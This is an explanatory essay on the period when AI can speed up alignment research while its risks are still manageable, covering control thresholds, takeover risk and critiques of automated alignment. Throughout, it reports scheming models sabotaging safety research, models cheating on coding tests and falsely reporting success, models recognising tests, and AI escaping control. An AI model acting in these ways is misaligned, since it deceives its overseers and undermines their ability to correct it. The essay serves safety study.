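# The window when AI is useful for alignment research but not yet catastrophically dangerous

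## Why a period of useful but manageable AI matters

Many plans for building advanced AI safely assume a period in which AI systems can do a substantial share of AI safety research while the danger from those systems is still manageable. The window is the range of AI capability where both conditions hold, and the time developers spend in that range. It opens at a lower threshold, where AI begins to speed up safety research substantially, and closes at an upper threshold, where catastrophic risk stops being manageable. The upper threshold depends partly on countermeasures, meaning everything outside a model's own motives that limits the harm it can do, such as security, monitoring and defences in the wider world.

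Developers keep today's models in line largely through human supervision, but people may be unable to supervise systems much more capable than they are. AI about as good as a human expert might help find a better method before far more capable AI arrives. Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself* traces this hope to OpenAI, whose superalignment team aimed in 2023 to build an automated researcher at that level. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, called the window a "sweet spot" in a 2025 essay. He thought it was an important target but doubted that anyone could count on it existing or lasting long.

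### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. It concerns a model's motives, which are separate from its skill and from ordinary morality. A well-aligned model may be too weak to finish its task, and a model that runs a phishing campaign at a criminal's request is, in this sense, aligned with the criminal. Capabilities research, which tries to improve what AI systems can do, is a far larger field. By Transformer's count, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025.

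Developers have commercial reasons to do some of the work that alignment researchers would want anyway, because businesses that buy a model want accurate answers without flattery.

The two groups of researchers also do similar work. Both write code, train models, run experiments and read the results, so a model that helps with one kind of research will usually help with the other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system could work on alignment too. Alignment researchers already use models to run experiments, to interpret the inner workings of other models and to search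 those models' written reasoning for signs of cheating.

The help is uneven, though, because developers find it easiest to train a model on work that a computer can score, and capabilities research has plenty of that. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, separates empirical alignment research, where experiments can show an idea to be wrong, as in ordinary science, from conceptual alignment research, where people mainly check an argument by thinking hard about it. He is more hopeful about automating the empirical kind, and wants to use it to build better ways of checking conceptual work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect*, argues that the bottleneck is human judgment, because someone has to turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide which questions are worth the effort. In March 2026, he expected that models would not replace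 people at this within 18 months.

Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, give that view some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two models of similar overall ability but different capability profiles (what each is good and bad at) could differ a good deal in how much they help alignment research and how much harm they could do.

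### The two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the situation as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, people and AI systems together build a more capable model. Developers then use that model to help build the next one, so the quality of the AI labour rises with each round. If the loop is strong enough, capability increases quickly, possibly past the point where anyone can control the models.

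METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this loop inside a company. A small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

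A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this through with a simple growth model:

- Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If overall progress doubles and compute grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms has to more than double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
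- Better algorithms come from labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the unaided amount.

Cotra stresses that the last figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. If alignment research depends on experiments in the same way, the same square root applies, so ten times the labour with no extra computing power would speed it up only about threefold.

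In Carlsmith's safety loop, people apply the AI labour they can already use safely to making the next level of AI safe to use. The main example is alignment research, but the work also includes better ways to measure risk and to hold capability back when the risk is too high. AI systems could also help protect the world against attack, for instance by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Each gain gives people safe access to more capable AI, which can then do more safety work.

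The safety loop can keep the capabilities loop in check either by outpacing it, so that developers always know how to handle the models they have, or by restraining it. The drawback of restraint is that safety researchers don't get better AI labour while capabilities are held still, so they have to make the most of the models they already have.

Alignment work that stayed at human speed would fall behind AI-accelerated capabilities research. If capabilities research doubled its pace while alignment research did not speed up, each capability advance would arrive in half the time, with half as much alignment work done to prepare for it. The speedup may be much larger. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. Hiring would not close such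 a gap, since experts take years to train and a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Carlsmith notes that this argument fails if making advanced AI safe requires little work, or if people hold back capabilities for long enough.

The safety loop also depends on AI systems doing honest work. A scheming model, which hides its own aims while appearing to cooperate, might plant errors in alignment research or hold back its best ideas while working normally on everything else. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warns that if the first AI systems to take on important alignment projects by themselves are inclined to sabotage, developers will at best lose the use of their strongest tools, and at worst trust those tools and overlook the damage.

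### Danger, speed and competition

Catastrophic risks from AI fall into three broad categories. People could misuse AI to do grave harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Misaligned AI systems could pursue aims that nobody intended and resist or escape human control. AI could also disrupt society, even if every system does as its user asks, by changing work, politics or war faster than institutions can adapt. These risks may become unmanageable at different levels of capability, so misuse or disruption could close the window before misalignment does.

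The length of the window depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, which could range from months (a fast takeoff) to many years (a slow one). The window also depends on competition, because a developer's lead time limits how long it can stop advancing before a rival catches up. A company with a two-month lead cannot pause for a year to do alignment research without losing its lead, unless its rivals also pause.

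Some plans end in a handoff, in which people leave AI systems to manage AI development and its risks. People can use AI for alignment research without a handoff, supervising and correcting the work as long as they can judge it. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes one plan that includes a handoff, illustrates how much AI's relative strengths matter. If a safe handoff requires conceptual research that is hard to check, and AI is comparatively bad at that research, AI may already be speeding up capabilities research enormously by the time it is good enough for a handoff.

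Researchers often track how capable models are becoming by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the human times. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put leading models at around 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and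 colleagues) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It does not mean that a model can do everything a professional does in eight hours. The tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the people timed on them know little of the background, so the fair comparison is with a new hire. The horizon also varies widely by field. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

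### The questions and the evidence

Anyone who wants to rely on the window needs to know whether it exists and whether it has already begun. They also need some idea of what would end it, how long it could last, and whether people can extend it.

Most of the debate started with conceptual argument, because nobody has yet seen AI that can take control from people. Reasoning about what alignment research and a takeover would each require can show what the window depends on and what would count as evidence against it. But argument alone gives no numbers, and it can fail to describe real AI systems. One reader of Carlsmith's essay complained that its categories sort people's worries about AI and may not fit the problems that real systems will pose. Carlsmith acknowledged this risk but kept his simple picture, which treats capability as a single line, deliberately giving up detail for clarity.

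Controlled experiments give the most direct evidence about the lower threshold. Researchers give models an alignment problem and compare the results with what people achieve. Choosing the problem is difficult. Anthropic explains that it tests automated research on known alignment failures partly because public benchmarks exist for failures such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). No such benchmark exists for finding out what a model knows but does not report. A strong result on the measurable problems is evidence that AI can help, but it does not show how well AI would do where people cannot easily tell good work from bad.

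Evaluators use safety tests to find out whether a model could do something dangerous, or whether it would. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own matters a great deal here, but the alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for it.

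Deployed systems meet real users and real attackers, so their record is less artificial than tests, but it covers only existing models. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about more able models working independently. Companies also hold much of the best information and decide what to release. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that one in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

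Growth models and forecasts are the main evidence on how long the window could last, but they depend heavily on their assumptions. Cotra's tenfold figure would change if labour and computing power did not matter equally. Extrapolation carries a similar risk. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's time horizons with OpenAI's data on its own research work, and found the estimates 33 times too long at an 80% success rate. Results in OpenAI's data also vary by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. METR's own cautions would lead one to expect part of Naam's gap, because he compares tidy test problems with messy company work. Alignment research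 is also messy, so a forecaster who takes the start of the window directly from a time-horizon chart will probably put it too early.

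## How the beginning and end of the window are defined

A time-horizon chart shows how quickly models are improving, but marking the window on it requires first deciding what a model must be able to do at each end. In 2025, Carlsmith proposed a definition based on whether AI could take control from people. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen proposed three more detailed thresholds based on how an AI company could use and contain its models.

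### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety sweet spot" is a range of capability where the most advanced AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have put in place.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes improving safety as strengthening any of three "security factors": safety progress, which lets people develop more capable AI safely; risk evaluation; and capability restraint. He explains them by imagining an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anything touches them. The slime represents loss of control over AI. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight for spotting it, and capability restraint is standing still until the way is clear.

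AI may become useful for different security factors at different levels of capability. For instance, it might help governments coordinate before it is much use for alignment research. Carlsmith therefore allows that each security factor could have its own sweet spot.

The lower end depends on what a model could do if developers successfully elicited its abilities and gave it plenty of computing power. He doesn't say how much computing power, or how big an improvement must be to count as radical. A model that could do excellent alignment research meets the condition even if nobody can tell its good ideas from its bad ones, so a developer can be in the sweet spot and still get very little useful research from the model.

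At the upper end, having "no option" means that any attempt by an AI system to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of success. This could be because the system is too weak, because countermeasures would defeat it, or because it doesn't make and carry out plans at all. Whether a system is inside the sweet spot depends on whether an attempt could succeed, not on whether the system would want to make one. The definition doesn't guarantee that AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, and some people think the dangerous level comes first or at the same time, which would leave no sweet spot.

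The sweet spot is similar to the window, but it begins when AI is useful for any work that improves safety, not just alignment research. It ends when AI could disempower humanity, whereas the window can end earlier if misuse or social disruption becomes unmanageable.

Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He thinks people could keep using AI for safety work in this zone, but only if they have learned enough about shaping its motives and keep learning as its capability rises. He also expects anyone who builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to have to enter the zone eventually. Containing an AI with superhuman strategies would take superhuman oversight, so at some point countermeasures alone will probably not be enough.

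The danger grows gradually within the spicy zone. It is greater if a few AI systems could take control than if millions would have to act together, and greater if there are many ways to do it. An AI that would never use violence might still be willing to use deception, so each additional route is another one the AI would have to refuse. As the chance of success rises, a weaker desire for power is enough to make the attempt look worthwhile.

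A developer has to prove different things on each side of the boundary between the two zones. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes structured arguments a developer could make that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the AI is unable to cause one, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the AI is trustworthy despite being able to do harm. For much more powerful systems, it could defer to credible AI advisers. In the sweet spot, showing inability or control is enough. In the spicy zone both arguments fail, at least for takeover, so the developer needs evidence about the AI's motives, which is much harder to get.

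### Three thresholds for an AI company

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Greenblatt and Larsen's Alignment Roadmap, a supplement to that plan, covers a less cooperative future in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to 12 months and is willing to give up some of that lead for safety. The roadmap is a set of rough research notes, so its thresholds are working definitions and its numbers are guesses.

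**Initial transformative AI** is AI that either speeds up the labour in AI research and development more than threefold or can do virtually all of the job of a fairly senior research engineer working remotely in early 2025. Models below this threshold are too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research. Above it, models are very useful, but scheming becomes a serious concern because it could do real damage if nobody took precautions.

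In Cotra's growth model, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so three times the labour would speed research up only about 1.7 times. Cotra estimates that Anthropic had at least four times the labour it would have had without AI, which would put the company past the threshold of three times by October 2026. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up is lower, at 1.4 times. By the same steps, that implies only two to three times the labour, which would leave Anthropic at the threshold or just short of it.

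AI probably speeds up alignment research less than AI research as a whole. Alignment research is more confused and harder to check, although it may also depend less on computing power. One estimate in the roadmap is that safety research accelerates by the AI research multiplier raised to the power of 0.6. If AI research goes 15 times as fast, which is where Greenblatt and Larsen place a "superhuman coder", safety research goes about five times as fast. A threefold acceleration becomes about 1.9 times, so a company could reach initial transformative AI before it had doubled the pace of its safety work. Anyone who wants a bigger boost than that before saying the window has opened would need to set the lower threshold somewhat higher.

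**Min-H**, short for "minimum handoff", is the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work. A model at this level can at least automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety, perhaps after its developer has improved some particular skills. Min-H measures only capability, so a scheming model can also reach it, and handing over to that model would be a disaster.

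According to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a handoff would require an AI that can do messy conceptual research well, foresee safety problems and make good strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent. Matching the best human experts at this is a reasonable target, though nobody really knows what would be enough. Redwood Research favours handing off to an AI only slightly more capable than the minimum required, because more capable models are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming.

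Min-H is hard to place because nobody knows how far models will lag at conceptual work. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI research will be sped up at that point is 5 to 100 times.

A handoff in this sense leaves some decisions with people. Redwood Research wants the AI to remain correctable and people to decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth. It also allows for a partial handoff, where people trust AI with only some tasks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues against the broader idea of planning for AIs to take charge, and knows of no better alternative than not building superintelligence.

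**Max-C**, for "maximum controllable", is the highest level of capability at which a developer can still contain its models effectively. A model is past Max-C if it can defeat the developer's control measures, or if those measures are too burdensome for the useful work the developer gets. For example, if a company could contain a very capable model only by restricting it so tightly that it produced almost nothing, that model would be past Max-C.

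The thresholds divide up the range of capability as follows, if Max-C is higher than Min-H.

| Range | What is true there | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Initial transformative AI to Max-C | AI speeds up research a great deal, and its developer can contain it | The window as a whole, and Carlsmith's sweet spot |
| Initial transformative AI to Min-H | AI does much of the work, but people have to manage it | The part of the window before any handoff is possible |
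| Min-H to Max-C | AI is capable enough to take over the management, and its developer can still contain it | The part of the window for preparing and testing a handoff |
| Above Max-C | The developer can't contain the AI and still get worthwhile work from it | Roughly the spicy zone |

Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be the higher of the two, but they aren't sure. If it is lower, there is no range for preparing a handoff. A company could still get a lot of alignment research out of contained models, but before any model was capable enough to take over, the company would have to rely on the motives of models it could not contain.

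Redwood Research describes one way this could happen. A handoff involves problems with very little data, so it might require an AI that learns from a few examples as well as the best human experts do. Such an AI could also train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, so it might soon become vastly superhuman in most fields, and people would probably be unable to contain it. Redwood Research tentatively thinks a handoff doesn't require such efficient learning, because AI could compensate with more data and other advantages.

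Max-C differs slightly from the top of the sweet spot because it depends on measures the developer applies to its own models, while Carlsmith also counts defences in the wider world. If the rest of the world were well enough defended, a model could escape its developer's control and still have no realistic chance of disempowering humanity. That model would be past Max-C but still inside the sweet spot.

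### Why the upper threshold moves

Because the upper threshold depends on countermeasures, people can raise it without changing any model. Better cybersecurity makes it harder for an AI to copy itself onto outside computers or break into new ones. Fast, cheap diagnostic tests and good protective equipment limit the harm from an engineered disease. AI can help build such defences, and Carlsmith notes that time in the sweet spot can be used to widen it. The threshold can also fall if thieves steal a model and run it without its developer's safeguards, which immediately makes the same capability more dangerous.

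When the window ends also depends on the risk. Whether a misaligned AI could seize control depends on its capabilities relative to the obstacles it faces. Misuse depends more on who has access. The risk from a model that is very good at biology might be manageable while only a few vetted researchers use it, but not once anyone can download it. Social disruption has little to do with how well a developer guards its models.

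People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about where the window ends, because they accept different amounts of risk. Carlsmith notes that his picture works with any safety standard, such as a fixed probability of failure. If a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and a company accepts 1 in 20, the company will think the window is still open long after the government thinks it has closed. In the roadmap, the responsible company sometimes goes ahead despite substantial risk, because it expects a worse outcome if a less careful rival overtakes it. The risk it treats as manageable therefore depends partly on what its rivals are doing.

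Developers also differ in how powerful an AI they can handle safely. Carlsmith gives each developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", which runs up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its range. Two companies with equally capable models can have very different ranges if only one has good security and careful staff. Companies can widen each other's ranges by sharing safety research, but caution at one does not ensure caution at another. A model that could cause a global catastrophe can end the window for everyone, even if only the least careful developer has exceeded its safety range.

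### Two models with the same overall ability

A single measure of capability is not enough to tell whether a model is in the window, as a made-up example shows. Suppose testers score two models from 0 to 100 on four skills. To be a real help with alignment research, a model needs at least 60 in both running experiments and conceptual research. One company's countermeasures can handle scores of up to 70 in cyberattack and up to 60 in designing biological weapons.

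| Skill | Needed or tolerable | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | At least 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Conceptual research | At least 60 | 70 | 35 |
| Cyberattack | At most 70 | 55 | 80 |
| Designing biological weapons | At most 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | | 60 | 60 |

Both models average 60, but only Model A is in the window. It is good enough at both kinds of research, and the company can manage its dangerous skills. Model B is too weak at conceptual research to help enough, and its skill at cyberattacks makes it unsafe.

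Suppose that defenders fix enough software flaws to raise the tolerable score for cyberattack to 85. Model B is no longer too dangerous, but it is still not useful enough to be in the window. Or suppose that Model A belongs to a company with such poor security that the tolerable score is only 50. Model A is then outside the window, even though its skills have not changed.

Redwood Research wants developers to aim for something like Model A, by making AI able to automate safety work sooner relative to the points at which it becomes more dangerous. Real skills are harder to separate than the scores in the table, because a model that writes good code for experiments can often write good code for attacks. Redwood Research accepts that improving the useful skills may also speed up AI progress in general. It thinks it is possible, though unlikely, that AI will be able to take over before it can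 fully automate safety work, because a takeover may not require all the same skills. Such an AI would look more like Model B.

### Wentworth's objection

The reader who complained about the categories in Carlsmith's essay was the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In a further comment, he called it an obvious oversimplification to treat capability as a single quantity, though a reasonable one for a toy model. The safety range bothered him more, because safety depends on so much besides how capable the AI is. He pointed out that the most capable AI a company "could" safely deploy might mean any of these:

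- the most capable AI it could deploy safely if it did everything right, by the best current understanding;
- the most capable AI it could deploy safely, given how well its staff really work together;
- the most capable AI it can actually aim for and actually survive.

He doubted that any company of more than about ten people had ever met the first standard in a new field, or ever would.

Wentworth also asked whose safety range mattered, given that survival depends on every developer staying within its own, and who would track the risk and inform decision-makers. He saw no good reason to treat the capability frontier and the safety range separately, because he doubted that most actions change only one of them. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more capable of useful work.

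Carlsmith replied that he had already named many of these complications in his earlier essay, including the importance of multiple developers and the difference between what a developer can do safely and what it would do in practice. He agreed that the frontier and the range are not independent, but found it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that people's ability to make AI safe has to keep up. He had deliberately not specified who evaluates the risk, because that would add too much detail.

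Carlsmith has a good answer to the objection that capability is not a single line. He wrote that capability is "extremely multi-dimensional", and that with many dimensions the aim becomes to avoid unsafe regions. In the cave analogy, the explorers can walk around a patch of slime as well as melt it. The example of the two models similarly sets limits on several skills at once instead of one upper limit, so the idea of a window still applies.

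Carlsmith's answer on the safety range is weaker. He acknowledges that a developer may fall short of what it could do safely, but he doesn't say which version of the range to use, and the choice can change the upper threshold a lot. Max-C has the same problem, since measures that work for a careful team with plenty of time may fail for a tired team in a race. A company deciding whether to train a more capable model should use Wentworth's last version, which allows for the company's own mistakes. That version is also the hardest to estimate in advance, and Carlsmith lists the difficulty of knowing when one is in the sweet spot as one reason people might fail to benefit from it.

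## Arguments over whether the window exists

Critics have made four main arguments against counting on the window. One, from the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), implies that no window exists. The other three imply that the window is shorter than its supporters hope, or that the research done in it is harder to trust.

### Alignment has to come first

MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discuss the idea of getting AI to solve alignment in chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their reasoning is roughly this:

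1. Working out how to align superintelligence takes an AI smarter than the most brilliant people. An AI at ordinary human level would fail at it.
2. An AI that smart is already too dangerous to build without knowing how to align it.
3. Nobody can trust such an AI until people have solved alignment.
4. So people have to solve alignment before AI can do it for them.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, saw no way to get everyone to stick to weak, safe systems, and thought that failing on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. He also warned against expecting AI to stay at human level for long, citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself.

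The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is about solving alignment, while the window only requires AI to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt makes this distinction in a discussion of Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He argues that AI must be fully competitive with human experts if people are going to defer to it, but not if they only want to work faster. He thinks AI that could do week-long machine-learning tasks by itself, without having any interesting ideas, could plausibly speed up safety work 5 to 10 times if it were cheap and fast enough.

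Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, doubted this. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole project goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work only doubles the pace. A fivefold speed-up requires AI to do 80%, and a tenfold speed-up 90%. Gillen put the requirement above 90%, because researchers lose time communicating and often have to know the details of an experiment to learn anything from it. He thought real progress on alignment meant a person coming to understand intelligence and agency deeply, and he didn't expect week-long experiments to make up 90% of that.

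Part of this dispute is settled, because some useful help does arrive before AI can take over. Existing models already run alignment experiments while people remain in control of them, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that automated researchers reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on. MIRI's argument can still hold for the hardest part of the problem, if that part needs superhuman intelligence.

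Carlsmith thinks an AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research as well as the top human experts, because a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. So for at least some period before a loss of control, someone would probably have an AI with the necessary ability. This argument implies that the ability to do the research arrives no later than the ability to take over, but it doesn't establish how long the gap between them is or whether developers could get the research out of the AI safely.

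Carlsmith aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP. They might also be able to build only the MVP unaided and need its help to build the superintelligence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a similar hope, in which people first build a robustly aligned replacement for human researchers and it then resolves the remaining problems.

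Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI replacement for human researchers would get stuck where human researchers are stuck. That is a claim about how hard alignment is, and it would also apply to a century of patient human work. If such work would eventually succeed, AI of the same quality should succeed sooner. If it wouldn't, Carlsmith sees two options: never build superintelligence, or find ways to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. He thinks automated research would still be worthwhile in that case, because it could produce evidence of how bad the situation is.

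### People can't tell good research from plausible errors

AI that is capable enough to do alignment research and still manageable might produce work that looks right but isn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this worry in detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that automated alignment could go badly wrong even without sabotage by scheming models, and they set aside the case where nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it.

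They imagine AI development as a series of agents. Agent N works with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The argument against relying on this process goes as follows:

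1. The assessment has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from human judgement pick up its flaws, and human reviewers then miss the errors that result.
4. In most fields, later experiments expose errors like these. In alignment, an assessment that is too optimistic can lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.
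5. So the process could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no person or AI intends to deceive anyone.

One of these fuzzy tasks is deciding what an experiment implies. Researchers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much they can infer from the results about the advanced AI.

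Combining evidence that isn't independent can make a risk look much smaller than it is. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a new model is scheming at 50%. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that makes them worthless. The risk in that case is still 50%, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. That is about fifty times higher, even if the papers contain no other mistakes.

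Human research has these problems too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch:

- Training an AI to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
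- Copies of one model share the same weights and training, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
- Solutions for superintelligence may depend on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

The volume of research also makes review harder. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, one ten-thousandth of the total. Lermen expects that share to fall below a millionth by 2030 if computing power keeps growing at its current rate. People would then have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems. Reviewers don't need to read everything, but they need some way of knowing which parts matter.

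Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often reviewers would miss a serious error, but they do cite failures in current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so they show that models produce misleading work but not that it gets past review. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a more direct test, in which safety researchers would unknowingly review faulty AI work to see if they spot the flaws. Its author thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

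### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith's reply is to begin with empirical alignment research, because people can evaluate it fairly well. He compares it to "normal science" such as biology and physics, where people can check their judgement against experiments and mathematics. It is harder to evaluate than "number-go-up" work, in which a score either improves or doesn't, but people have a much better record at it than at conceptual research.

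He also suggests ways to test methods of checking conceptual work. Researchers could, for example, keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, in which experts supply the right answers and non-experts do the checking.

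Clymer's answer is that developers could train AI to investigate well without first knowing the right answers themselves. Graders would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties, using questions on which they have no strong opinions. Developers could then test the agents by withholding everything published after 2020 and checking whether they rediscover the main findings. A commenter on his post objected that subtly wrong work can be very hard to tell from good work, and that finding the mistakes in a model's mathematics or code can take longer than doing the work oneself.

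Bowkis and colleagues see gaps in both approaches. If developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones, what it learns can only be as good as those tests. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and someone still has to combine the answers. Debate, one of the best-known methods, treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, but a safety assessment consists of interdependent probabilities, which existing methods cannot combine satisfactorily.

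Carlsmith accepts part of this. He says that any safety case for an alignment MVP is partly a conceptual project, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without much help from AI. His plan therefore gives good reason to use AI to run experiments, but much weaker reason to trust the final judgement that a more capable AI is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors in that judgement.

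### Automation helps capabilities research more

Lermen also argues, in three steps, that automation favours capabilities research over alignment research:

1. Developers can most easily automate research whose results a computer can score.
2. Capabilities research has many such scores, and alignment research has few.
3. Automation will therefore speed up capabilities research more.

Lermen concludes that alignment research may not be ready by the time AI reaches a level at which nobody can correct a misaligned system. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best published result was around 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models had passed 85% by early 2026. No comparable score shows whether a model is honest or avoids seeking power.

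Behavioural tests have a further weakness, because models can often detect when they are being tested. In one kind of test, only about 1% of transcripts from Anthropic's Mythos Preview included a mention of being tested, but probes of the model's internal activity found signs of this recognition in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misbehaviour rose modestly. A model may therefore score well partly because it recognised the test.

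In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argued that most research on directing AI would probably also help people make it more capable, and that a real science of AI would make it more powerful well before it solved alignment. A plan in which each model aligns the next would then fail at the first model that can build its successor but can't align it.

Models can fake high performance by cheating on coding tests, so Lermen goes too far in saying that capabilities research has the advantage of scores a model can't fake. Carlsmith points out that such cheating slows capabilities research too, so companies have good commercial reasons to prevent it. Businesses also want AI that can do biology or plan strategy, where success is hard to score, and methods developed for those fields might carry over to alignment. He is only partly reassured, because developers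 can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a flawed safety case. The methods might also arrive too late if companies automate AI research first and biology long afterwards.

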